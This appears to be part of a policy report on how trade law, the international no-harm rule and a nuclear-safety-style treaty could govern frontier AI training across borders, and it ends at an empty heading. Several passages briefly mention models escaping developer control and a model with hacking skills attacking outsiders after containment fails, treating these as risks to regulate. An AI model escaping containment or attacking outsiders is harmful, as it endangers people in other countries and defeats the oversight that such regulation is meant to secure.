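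In a legal appendix, Trager and colleagues list four factors that panels weigh: the importance of the interest, how much the measure helps protect it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They are optimistic about all four, and given the stakes, they are surely right about the importance of the interest.

The measure's contribution is more doubtful. In the invented example of Country A's two refusals, C's model carried a 2% risk of global catastrophe, and refusing it reduced that risk by only 0.2 percentage points. If C's developer instead complied, and this halved the risks from theft (0.5%) and from accidents in training or testing (0.3%), the total would fall by 0.4 points, twice the reduction from refusal. A's rule therefore reduces risk more when developers comply than when A refuses their models. To defend the rule, A would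 need evidence that developers value its market enough to comply, which the EU could probably provide and a small country could not.

C would also suggest alternatives. A label wouldn't be enough, because customers who ignored it would expose everyone else to the danger. Tests of the finished model wouldn't show how securely the developer had stored it. The most serious alternative is an international agreement, which the 1991 panel suggested to the United States. But A can't conclude one alone, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised shrimp ban after the United States had made a serious effort to negotiate a treaty, even though none was in place.

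The chapeau is where governments have most often lost, and the earlier cases amount to a fairly practical list of mistakes to avoid:

- A should hold its own developers to the rule. If it had one promising company and set the threshold just above that company's largest model, a panel would suspect protectionism.
- It should make no exemptions for friends. Excusing American developers under political pressure while refusing Chinese ones with the same security would repeat Belgium's error.
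- It should accept different methods that work equally well, as the United States eventually did with shrimp.
- It should set a fixed target. "As secure as our best developer is this year" would leave foreign companies guessing, as Mexico's fishermen were.
- It should negotiate with C before it refuses anything.

This list also gives reasons to be less optimistic than the appendix. Trager and colleagues assume that countries would restrict trade under an agreed international standard, which would answer most complaints about unilateral action, but no such standard exists yet. Their plan also certifies countries rather than companies, so it is a country-based measure in Howse and Regan's sense and would almost certainly need an exception. A careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its market because of its government's failings, as Mexican boats that spared dolphins did.

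Soprana's analysis contradicts theirs less than it seems to, because it concerns bans on certain uses of AI, not conditions on training, and because a measure that conflicts with a WTO obligation can still be lawful under an exception. Together, the two analyses suggest that a rule like A's would be open to challenge, but that A would have a good chance of winning if it had drafted the rule well.

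### Could a government plead national security instead?

GATT, GATS and the WTO's agreement on intellectual property all let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This wording appears to give members unlimited discretion, and the United States has long read it that way. That reading would be convenient for a government that wants to refuse an AI model, because the security exceptions have no chapeau, so the government could openly treat allies better than rivals.

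But the exception applies only in certain circumstances, and the ones relevant to AI are supplies for the armed forces and "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that WTO judges may check whether such an emergency exists, and found that one did because of the conflict between the two countries. In 2022 other panels rejected the American claim that steel tariffs qualified for the exception.

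A government could make a strong case for refusing a model if a hostile state were using it to attack the country's power grid. The case would be much weaker if the government only feared that a company in a friendly country might have an accident, because there would be no emergency in relations between the two countries. The exceptions also cover action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, so a Security Council resolution on dangerous models would strengthen the case, but the United States and China, the two main hosts of frontier training, could each veto it.

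### Is it coercion?

Even a rule that passes all these tests may look like bullying. In the 1994 tuna case, Venezuela asked why a country that could ban tuna because of fishing methods couldn't also ban goods from places where workers earned low wages, or were forbidden (or allowed) to smoke. Vidigal and Donoghue take this concern seriously, because if discrimination were the only test, a large market could impose almost any policy on other countries by imposing it at home too. Developing countries already make this complaint about the EU's rules on deforestation and carbon.

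General international law gives little help to those who challenge such a refusal. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory, but may apply its own law at home to things that happened abroad. Refusing a model at the border counts as acting at home, even if the model was trained abroad. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered American economic pressure on Nicaragua, including a trade embargo and a 90% cut in Nicaragua's sugar quota. It found no breach of the customary rule against intervention, although the embargo violated a treaty between the two countries.

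Coercion has mattered somewhat more in trade law. The Appellate Body called the coercive effect on other governments perhaps the most conspicuous flaw in the original shrimp ban, but treated it as a form of discrimination. Vidigal and Donoghue doubt that coercion can work as a separate test. They accept that a country can't lawfully make all its trade with a partner depend on the partner adopting a policy it likes. But where a product or its production is connected to the harm, they think calling the restriction coercive "seems to miss the point".

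That seems right for a rule about securing the weights of the model on sale. The objection gets stronger as the rule has less to do with the product. If A refused C's models until C licensed every training run on its territory, including runs for C's army, A would be trying to dictate C's laws. If A also refused C's cars and wine, it would be restricting goods that have no link to the danger. A rule that a company can satisfy by itself is much safer legally than one that only its government can satisfy, but it doesn't affect developers in C that don't export.

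A country might have to compensate its trading partners even for a lawful rule. The 2024 text of the trade agreement between the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur includes a "rebalancing mechanism", which lets a party bring a dispute over a lawful measure that substantially reduces the benefits that party was promised. Vidigal and Donoghue think it may be hard to persuade judges and the public that a government should owe compensation for doing something legitimate. If such mechanisms spread, though, A might have to offer C lower tariffs on other products in return for keeping its rule on models.

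### Who would decide?

A WTO panel could still hear C's complaint, but C or A might never get a final ruling. The Appellate Body hasn't had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments, and it still couldn't hear them in 2026. The losing side can appeal anyway, and WTO members can't adopt the panel's report while an appeal is pending. The EU, China, Japan and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

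The EU could therefore get a binding ruling in a dispute over a Chinese model, but perhaps not over an American one. If it refused an American model and lost before a panel, it could appeal and keep the rule in place. If it won, the United States could appeal to block the ruling, and could impose tariffs in either case. In a dispute with the United States, which does most of the world's frontier training, the strength of the EU's legal argument might matter less than how much retaliation it was willing to bear.

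## How would a training condition on market access work in practice?

A training condition on market access lets a company sell a model in a country only if the developer trained and stored it in an approved way. Officials in the importing country would need to know what happened inside a foreign laboratory, most of which leaves no trace in the model. They could demand evidence about each developer, or check the developer's government and rely on it to oversee the developer. Trager and colleagues propose the second approach. The EU already demands evidence from foreign producers to limit deforestation and carbon emissions, and both schemes had run into problems by the end of 2026.

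### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write minimum standards for AI companies, data centres and national regulators. The IAIO would certify countries that put the standards into law and can enforce them, much as international bodies audit governments on aviation safety and money laundering.

Under the proposal, a certified country would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and would have to describe the data, procedure and hardware in advance. The developer would also need a company licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips would need the third kind, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed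 developers. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself.

Members would enforce the standards by refusing AI products unless every country in the supply chain was certified. They could also stop selling chips to uncertified countries. The import bar would extend even to goods developed with AI, so a member could refuse a car because its engineers had designed the brakes with a model from an uncertified country.

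### Making enforcement the default

When each government decides for itself whether to impose a trade ban, it has an incentive to free ride, because the cost of a ban falls on whoever imposes it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the bans a condition of certification.

Suppose Country A would lose €1 billion a year by refusing AI products from Country C, which has broken the rules, and that A's AI trade with the other members is worth €10 billion. If A keeps buying from C, it loses its own certificate and the others must shut it out of their markets, so it saves €1 billion and loses €10 billion. A's officials also don't need the courage to punish C, because A's law already requires the ban. Members that wanted to spare C would have to change their laws together, so the collective-action problem now makes leniency harder.

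If the United States leaves, however, A may have more reason to leave too. If A's AI trade is worth €15 billion with the United States and €5 billion with all the other members, A loses less by leaving than by enforcing the ban. Each departure makes membership less valuable to those who remain. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade of departures, and that founding this version would take more political will than founding one in which members are merely asked to adopt the bans. The mechanism is therefore weaker against the two countries that do nearly all frontier training than against countries that do little of it.

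### One model at the border

A laboratory in country C wants to sell a model to hospitals in country A. The model runs on computers in C, so no physical product passes through a port, and A has to place the obligation on someone within its jurisdiction, such as the company that resells access to the hospitals. A's regulator asks that company for a file on how the laboratory trained the model and how the laboratory's staff use it.

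| What A needs to know | Who could attest to it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | The data-centre operator, from its logs and electricity bills | The laboratory splits the run between sites, or omits an earlier model whose answers it trained on |
| Security of the weights | Specialists who try to break in | The laboratory shows them only its best-protected site |
| Tests during training | The laboratory, or an outside evaluator who was present | The laboratory leaves out bad results, or never noticed them |
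| Uses inside the company | The laboratory and its employees | Staff start using the model differently after the report, or use a stronger version that nobody mentioned |

Computing power is the easiest of these to check, because an inspector can compare the laboratory's figure with what the chips could have done. For example, a laboratory might declare 3 × 10²⁵ operations. According to the data centre's logs, 20,000 chips ran for 60 days, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, which comes to about 4.1 × 10²⁵. The missing 1.1 × 10²⁵ may have gone on failed experiments, but it would also be enough to train a second model above the EU's threshold, so the inspector can ask the laboratory to account for it.

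No similar calculation exists for security or internal use. Honest developers can also sign false statements about their tests because they may not know what their models are doing, as neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did during the break-ins of 2026. Outside evaluators help, but A may have to trust their conclusions too, because a developer can redact the evidence behind them, as Anthropic did with METR's.

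A statement from C's government would carry more weight than one from the laboratory, though the government may want the laboratory to succeed. Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared its inspections to a lift company's. He observed that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the company.

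Under this proposal, national regulators would still inspect leading companies, because foreign inspectors could learn how to build the models they were inspecting. That seems right for a technology that rival states want to copy, but country A would then receive the regulators' conclusion without most of the evidence behind it.

With certification, A would only need to establish the country where a laboratory trained the model. Laboratories in uncertified countries would then have a reason to hide where they trained their models. A model's weights do not reliably show where it was trained, so such a laboratory could send them to a partner in a certified country. The partner could train the model a little further and sell it as its own.

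### How the EU checks coffee and steel

The EU's deforestation law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya, wood and many products made from them. Companies may sell these only if nobody has deforested the land since the end of 2020 and the goods were produced legally under local law. The importer must file a statement that it has checked this, and is responsible if the goods do not comply. It must also give the coordinates of every plot to six decimal places, or about ten centimetres. A coffee blend from 500 farms needs 500 locations, and one recently cleared farm makes the whole blend illegal. According to Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation regulation officially postponed again* (2025), penalties may include confiscation and fines of at least 4% of a company's EU turnover.

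Officials can compare a plot's coordinates with satellite images without the farmer's help, but they find it harder to establish that the goods came from that plot. Earthsight's *Amendments to EUDR could harm EU efforts* reports that over €1.5 billion of Russian and Belarusian birch plywood entered the EU through third countries after the EU had imposed sanctions on it. Those traders were evading sanctions rather than the deforestation law, which didn't yet apply, but a seller could also route an AI model through a third country to hide its origin. The model would be harder to detect than plywood, which is bulky and passes through customs.

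The EU has twice postponed the law, which was originally due to apply from 30 December 2024. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* gives the new dates as 30 December 2026 for large operators and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. LexBlog attributes the second delay to doubts about whether the IT system was ready and to calls for simpler rules. The Commission also narrowed the law in July 2026, for example by dropping cattle hides (Baker McKenzie, *European Commission finalizes the EUDR product scope and information system*, 2026).

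Producers objected to the evidence they had to provide as well as the cost. Mongabay's *China is latest country to oppose EU regulation to track deforestation* (2024) reported that China had refused to share plot coordinates for security reasons, and that 27 American senators had called the requirement "nearly impossible" to meet. The law firm CMS, in an article written with a company that sells tools for sharing such data, says that China has no formal ban and that many Chinese firms already share coordinates. It says suppliers are wary because laws on mapping and data security are vague. Sharing details of a frontier laboratory's security arrangements will surely raise security concerns if sharing the location of a rubber plantation can.

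The EU also rates whole countries for deforestation risk, which is the closest parallel to the IAIO's certificates. AFP's *EU list of high deforestation risk nations raises eyebrows* (2025) reports that only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Myanmar were rated high-risk, while Brazil and Indonesia were rated standard. The four high-risk countries were already under EU sanctions. Malaysia, also rated standard, complained that the EU had used outdated data (AFP, *Malaysia disputes EU's deforestation risk rating, citing outdated data*, 2025). The IAIO would probably find it much harder to reject the United States or China than North Korea.

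The carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser. It is closer to what AI would need, because the evidence of those emissions is inside a factory. The foreign manufacturer measures its emissions and hires an accredited verifier, whose report the importer can use, according to EPA Ireland's *Accreditation and Verification*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) normally requires the verifier to visit the plant in the first year and at least every two years after that. An error of more than 5% in a product's emissions per tonne counts as material.

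Two features of the EU's carbon border scheme (CBAM) would be useful for AI. First, the verifier has to record the origin of precursors, such as iron that another plant supplied to a steelworks. A similar rule could require a developer to name any model that it had modified or whose answers it had used in training. Second, the scheme applies default values to importers without verified data. SCS Global Services' *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification* gives the mark-up on these values as 10% in 2026, rising to 30% in 2028, so importers without verified data usually pay more. A regulator could likewise treat an undocumented model as dangerous until its developer showed otherwise.

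However, a visit every two years would not be enough. A steelworks may use the same process for decades, and its verifier can't skip a visit after a significant change. But an AI developer may change its process with every training run. A verifier also couldn't allow a 5% error in security, because one stolen password might be enough to lose the model's weights.

The carbon scheme has moved faster than the deforestation law, with fees applying to imports since January 2026. India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised it as unilateral, and the dispute resurfaced at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Verifiers could join the official registry only from September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance*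 (2026). But negotiators agreed on 1 December to add 417 products containing steel or aluminium from 2028, with a procedure for temporary exemptions (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Starting with a few basic materials and adding finished goods later looks wiser than the IAIO's bar on anything that AI helped to develop.

### Models that the condition would miss

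Foreign producers can meet a condition on exports without changing much at home. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, calculates that the Chinese exports covered by the carbon scheme are only 0.8% of China's flat steel production. If exported goods had average Chinese emissions, the annual fees would reach €1,385 million by 2034. If China reserved its cleanest products for Europe, the fees would fall to €303 million, even if the other steelworks changed nothing. An AI developer could likewise train one model carefully for export and take less care with the rest.

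Whether the condition applies to a single model or to a whole country makes a large difference to what it misses.

| Model | Condition on each model sold | Certification of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Used only inside the company | Missed | Covered if the country licenses all large training runs |
| Built for the state or the military | Missed | Missed if built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes |
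| Weights downloaded without a seller | Mostly missed | Covered only if the developer's country is certified |
| Sold only in the home market | Missed | Covered if the government wants a certificate for other reasons |

Trager and colleagues leave out military and intelligence projects because they expect agreement on them to be slower and think serious risks will appear first in the private sector. Leaving them out is a reasonable place to start, but it gives a government an obvious way to shield a favoured project.

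A training condition could still cover some uses of free weights. The deforestation law covers goods that a business gives away, and a rule on AI could similarly cover a company that builds a product on free weights or a website that hosts them. It could do little about someone who downloads the weights from a foreign site, and nothing about a person abroad who uses them to attack A.

### What a condition could still add

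A condition could cover some unsold models if it applied to the developer's sites. Carbon verifiers record a whole plant's emissions as well as those of its exported goods. Similarly, A could require secure storage and contained tests wherever the developer trains, tests or keeps a model it sells in A. A rule requiring contained tests of models on sale would have covered the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol alongside its unreleased prototype. A developer could avoid such a rule by paying for a separate site for its prototypes.

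The paperwork should also be easier for AI than for coffee. Under the deforestation law, companies have to trace the output of huge numbers of farms, while frontier training happens at a small number of sites. Developers might also start keeping better records before the rule applied. The Commission's 2026 review, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*, found that companies were already investing more in tracing their supplies, although the Commission was judging its own law.

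Certification adds a source of pressure that a condition on individual models lacks. A laboratory that sells only in C has no reason to care about A's rules, but C's carmakers would care if A might refuse cars designed with uncertified AI, and C's data-centre companies would care if they need foreign chips. These companies would have a reason to lobby C's government for safety rules that the laboratory opposes.

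## What does a state owe other countries for dangers that start on its territory?

International law's no-harm rule requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't seriously harm other countries. Unlike a condition on imports, it binds the country where the danger starts, whether or not a developer there wants to sell anything abroad. The rule probably applies to frontier training, though no international court has said so. Other countries would have trouble bringing the United States or China before a court for breaking it, but they can still use it to judge what the two governments do.

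### Fumes, mines and pulp mills

The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), on climate change, traces the rule to a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia. Its sulphur fumes drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that a state may not let anyone use its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state. This applied only when the consequences were serious and the evidence was "clear and convincing". A private company owned the smelter, but Canada had to make sure it stopped causing damage.

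The rule also covers dangers other than pollution. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had warned nobody.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. The International Court of Justice held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. This includes having suitable rules, enforcing them and assessing risky projects beforehand. The court found that Uruguay had broken a river treaty by authorising the mills before properly informing Argentina. But Argentina couldn't prove that the one mill in operation caused unlawful pollution, so the mill stayed open and Argentina got no compensation.

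Lawyers call the required level of care "due diligence." A government hasn't broken the rule if it regulated a chemical plant well and the plant leaked anyway. But it may have broken the rule before any leak if it never inspected the plant.

Weak domestic laws do not excuse a state for failing to prevent harm to other countries. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which attacked American merchant ships for the Confederacy. Britain later argued that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that this standard overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws.

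### What must a government do beforehand?

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) sets out a procedure for applying the rule. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious.

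Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant near a border. The government must require the company to get permission before it starts, and again before any major change. The government must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the plant could do abroad. If the assessment shows a significant risk, the government must notify the countries likely to suffer, send them the technical information and give them up to six months to reply before it decides. They can ask for consultations on how to reduce the risk, but they can't veto the plant. If the talks fail, the government can approve the plant, though it must take the other countries' interests into account.

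A country that has received no notice can ask for one if it has documented reasons to think it is in danger. During the consultations that follow, if that country asks, the host must take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. Some of the duties still bind states as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as law. The ICJ has recognised duties to assess risks and, in some cases, to notify and consult. The six-month wait is better seen as a proposal.

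### The climate opinion

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about greenhouse gas emissions. Some governments argued that the no-harm rule covers only direct harm from one country to another, not harm from a global process to which every country contributes. In July 2025 the court unanimously rejected that argument.

It called the standard of diligence for the climate "stringent", because the science is beyond dispute and the risk threatens every state. Governments must regulate private companies. A state that fails to do so commits a wrong itself, so nobody has to show that a polluter was acting for the state. Governments must also look for the scientific information they need to judge the danger. A government that ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" has not been diligent, even if the science is uncertain.

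The court also held that states owe these duties to all other states, so a country can complain about a breach that hasn't harmed it. It can demand that the breach stop and that the responsible state compensate the victims, but it can't claim compensation for itself. This right to complain would be especially useful for AI, because before a catastrophe there are no victims to bring a claim.

The opinion isn't binding, and only part of it carries over to AI. The court based the duties owed to all states on a common interest in shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. A pandemic caused by a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people everywhere, but it isn't obviously damage to a shared environment. A court might also set a looser standard for AI, because experts agree less about the danger. Still, it would be odd to require a state to protect its neighbours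 from fumes and mines but let it ignore a danger that might kill far more of their people.

### Is a training run a hazardous activity?

A frontier training run could qualify even if an accident is very unlikely, because the 2001 articles expressly define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. Suppose a run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing an accident that kills ten million people abroad. The expected toll is 100 deaths, which most governments would not tolerate from a chemical plant. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, used a similar definition of risk in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders.

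Most AI training carries no such risk. The International Law Commission declined to list hazardous activities because new technology would soon make the list outdated, and because the danger usually depends on how people carry out an activity. A host country would therefore need its own way to identify dangerous training runs, such as a computing threshold combined with tests of what earlier models could do.

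The harm must also be foreseeable, and Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* notes that AI agents may act unpredictably. But a government doesn't have to predict exactly what a model will do, just as it doesn't have to predict which valve will fail in a chemical plant. The commission asks what a properly informed observer would have known. Since the break-ins of 2026, such an observer would know that a model with hacking skills can attack outsiders if its containment fails. A much larger disaster is harder to foresee, but California law already defines catastrophic AI risk, so the United States could hardly claim it had no warning.

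The most awkward requirement is that the harm come from an activity's "physical consequences". The commission added it mainly to exclude economic policy, such as a change in interest rates that causes a recession abroad. In its example of a weapons stockpile, the risk of an accidental explosion counts, but the risk that a government uses the weapons in a war does not, because that depends on a later decision.

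By this reasoning, a model that escapes its developer's control fits the articles better than one that a terrorist uses to design a virus. Even the escape is a doubtful case, because the model would spread as data over a network. Costa Rica holds that the duty to prevent harm covers non-physical harm done through digital technology. But in UN discussions, governments have treated due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm, and lawyers disagree about whether it is also binding. The older no-harm rule is not limited to physical consequences as the articles are, so a country complaining about AI would do better to rely on that rule and use the articles as a guide to reasonable care.

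*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues for another legal basis. It holds that states must regulate AI's risk of human extinction because of the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. This avoids the problem of physical consequences, but China has never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States denies that the treaty applies outside its territory. The ICJ also treated precaution as a guide to how much care a state must take, a smaller role than the paper gives it. The no-harm rule seems the firmer basis, since it has always been about people in other countries.

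### What would a careful host country do?

The table applies the 2001 articles to a frontier training run and compares the result with California's SB 53, one of the stronger laws in force in a host country.

| Duty | For a frontier training run | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Find the dangerous activities | Make developers register large runs | No registration |
| Authorise them in advance | License the run, and require a new licence before a major change | No licence |
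| Assess the harm abroad | Estimate the risk from theft, accidents and internal use, including to foreigners | Large developers assess catastrophic risk themselves |
| Monitor and enforce | Inspect security and containment, and stop unsafe runs | Confidential summaries, with no independent checks |
| Notify other countries | Describe the risk and wait for replies | No such duty |

These gaps wouldn't necessarily put the United States in breach. The articles leave the form of authorisation to each government, and federal officials could close the gaps in other ways. But a government that doesn't know which large runs are under way can't easily claim to be taking reasonable care.

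Luo (2026) suggests that compute governance, or control over the chips and data centres that AI needs, could give states the practical tools for due diligence. Luo writes about hostile operations short of armed force, but the idea also suits accidents, because a data-centre operator can tell the government about a large run before it starts. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, wants due diligence to become a continuous duty, with compulsory risk assessments for high-impact AI systems. This is already partly the law, because the commission's version of the duty lasts as long as the activity does. A continuous duty suits AI because developers keep changing their models after the first assessment.

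More than one state may have a duty to take care. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the United Arab Emirates would have the duty because the training took place on its territory, and the United States would probably share it because it has authority over OpenAI.

Under international law, rich states are held to a higher standard than poor ones. That is fair for a problem like climate change, but an AI model is no less dangerous when its host country has few inspectors. The lower standard for poor states does little harm while nearly all frontier training takes place in two powerful countries, but it would be a serious weakness if developers moved to a country that couldn't supervise them.

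### Whom would it have to tell?

A country may have to notify only one or two neighbours about a chemical plant near its border, but more than 190 countries about a frontier model that could cause a global catastrophe. Waiting six months for their replies could take longer than the training run. The commission accepts that states can share information through international organisations when many countries need it. The ICJ said that states can assess emissions through general procedures covering many activities, although especially significant projects still need their own assessments. A host country could similarly report its developers' plans to an international body once a year and send a separate notice about any training run expected to produce a dangerous new ability.

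Host governments would certainly object to disclosing secrets, and the articles let them withhold information that is vital to national security or would reveal industrial secrets. They must still share as much as they can, such as the general nature of the risk and the extent of the possible harm. The United States could therefore give hospitals abroad time to prepare by warning their governments that a coming model may be able to find flaws in common hospital software, without explaining how the developer trained it.

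The right to request a notice is less useful for AI than for a chemical plant. Kenya might learn from satellite images that a large data centre had opened, but it could not give a documented reason for asking about a prototype it had never heard of.

### After a breach

A state can break the no-harm rule without causing damage, so another country can demand that a careless host change its conduct without proving that it has suffered harm. To get compensation, the country must prove harm and, under the ICJ's test, a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the breach and the injury. Suppose a terrorist designs a virus with a free Chinese model whose developer had trained it on an American model's answers. Investigators would have to find out which model helped, how much it helped, and whether better regulation in either country would have prevented the attack. Marques (2026),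 in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, adds that the internal processes of AI systems are often hard to understand.

A loss-of-control accident at a single developer could be easier to trace than climate damage, which comes from billions of sources. But the developer and its government would hold most of the evidence. The commission would put more of the burden of proof on the host country, which would help the countries that were harmed if a court agreed.

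Even a successful claim might achieve little, because no payment can undo mass deaths, and the damage could exceed what any state can pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that researchers have studied liability and compensation for AI harm far less than prevention, particularly where the harm crosses borders. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a draft bill for American states that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. This liability would give developers a reason to be careful now, but the incentive is weakest for the largest disasters because a developer can't lose more than it owns.

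Most countries couldn't get a ruling against either main host anyway. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. An injured country could impose sanctions instead, but sanctions from a small country would put little pressure on either host.

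### A standard without a judge

States sometimes follow the no-harm rule, or admit to breaking it, without a court order. In 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz sent toxic chemicals down the Rhine into Germany, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry carefully enough. This is weak evidence of what China or the United States would do about a secret training run, because Switzerland was dealing with a friendly neighbour over pollution that everyone could see. But it shows that the rule can establish what a government should have done, which makes it harder for that government to treat an accident as bad luck.

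The rule would also cover activities that a trade condition misses, such as unsold models and state projects, although secrecy would make those hard to check. Other countries could cite the rule when they ask a host about its licensing and inspections. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and neither main host could veto the request.

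The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows exactly how much care is enough. Governments have written some of the duties for nuclear power stations into a treaty, but they have not done so for frontier AI training. A detailed standard could affect even countries that refuse to sign it, because the ICJ considers non-binding standards when it judges diligence. In its climate opinion, the court said that a state that hasn't joined the climate treaties and doesn't cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies meet its duties. If most countries agreed on how to secure model weights and contain tests, a host country that did neither would find it hard to argue that it was taking reasonable care.

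## What can the Convention on Nuclear Safety teach about a hazard that crosses borders?

Countries that join the Convention on Nuclear Safety promise to regulate their own nuclear power plants and to answer other governments' questions about how they do it. Nearly every country with a nuclear plant has joined, probably in part because the treaty creates no inspectors or penalties. For the same reason, the parties have had trouble changing what a reluctant member does. Japan had been reporting to them for more than a decade before the Fukushima accident in 2011, and for most of that time its regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A similar treaty on frontier AI would be easier to agree on than licences backed by trade bans, but it might change little in a careless host country.

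### What the parties promise

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Within months governments had agreed on two treaties, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on sending help. A treaty on preventing accidents took longer. The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for one in 1991, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. It took effect in October 1996. Čavoški (2013), in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, cites the lawyer Menno Kamminga as saying that the treaty arose from concern that Ukraine, Russia and Lithuania were still running reactors of the Chernobyl type.

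According to the text in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), responsibility for safety rests with "the State having jurisdiction" over the plant. That state's main duties are to:

- license every plant, inspect it, and be able to suspend or withdraw the licence;
- give the regulator enough authority, money and expert staff, and keep it effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy;
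- assess a site before anyone builds on it, and consult nearby countries that the plant is likely to affect;
- make sure that plants test their emergency plans, and give nearby countries the information they need for their own;
- review older plants, make all reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to close any plant that owners can't bring up to standard.

Most of these duties are vague, since a government usually has to take only "the appropriate steps". The preamble refers to safety principles rather than detailed standards. The IAEA publishes detailed standards separately, on matters such as floods and earthquakes. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Japanese government's inquiry into Fukushima, explains that governments can decide whether to adopt them.

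The convention doesn't provide for sanctions or a court. Parties that disagree about the treaty consult each other at a meeting, and any party can leave with a year's notice. The IAEA organises the meetings but has no power to enforce its safety advice. In 2011, when Iran was about to start its first nuclear power station, at Bushehr, an IAEA official said that the agency monitored the plant's safety "no more than we monitor any other nuclear plant in the world" (Reuters, *UN nuclear agency urges Iran to join safety forum*). The agency has much stronger powers to check that countries aren't secretly making nuclear weapons.

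### From national report to review meeting

The parties review one another in cycles of about three years. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) describes the most recent one.

| Step | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each party reports on how it carries out its duties | By 1 September 2025 | 13 of the 98 parties sent nothing and 11 were late |
| Parties read one another's reports and send written questions | By 15 December 2025 | 5,481 questions, though 33 parties asked none |
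| Parties answer the questions | By 16 March 2026 | 96% of answers were on time, and 79 questions got no answer |
| Parties meet in Vienna | 13–24 April 2026 | 87 parties attended |

A country without nuclear power can take part in all of this. Austria, for example, has no working nuclear plant but is close to Czech ones, and it can ask the Czech government how those plants would cope with a flood.

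In Vienna the parties split into seven groups, each mixing countries with large nuclear programmes and countries with small ones or none. Over five days, the countries presented their reports to their groups and took more questions. Each group then agreed by consensus on a short review of each country in it. The need for consensus gives a country some chance to soften criticism of itself. In 2026 the groups recorded 229 examples of good practice or good performance, 164 challenges for countries to address, and 57 suggestions for improvement.

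Little of this reaches the public. The debates are confidential, and all the countries must also agree on the published summary. It lists the countries that failed to send a report but doesn't link any of the 57 suggestions to a country. The IAEA publishes each country's report 90 days after the meeting unless that country objects.

Confidentiality can encourage officials to tell other regulators about weaknesses they would never admit to a newspaper. But it also keeps voters and journalists, who might have put pressure on the government, from hearing about them.

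### Japan before Fukushima

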